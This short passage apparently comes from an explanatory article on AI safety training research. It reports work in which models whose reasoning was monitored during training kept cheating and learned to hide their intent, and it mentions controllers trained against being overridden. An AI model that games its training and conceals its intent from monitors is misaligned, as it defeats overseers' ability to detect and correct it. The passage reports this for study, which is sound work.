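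Rodríguez and colleagues propose, but have not tested, training models on conflicting instructions where the correct answer is to admit the conflict. Penalizing the simulated controllers described earlier for being overridden taught them to propose fewer unsafe actions, but this may be risky with language models. Vaid cites research in which models whose reasoning was monitored during training kept cheating and learned to hide their intent.
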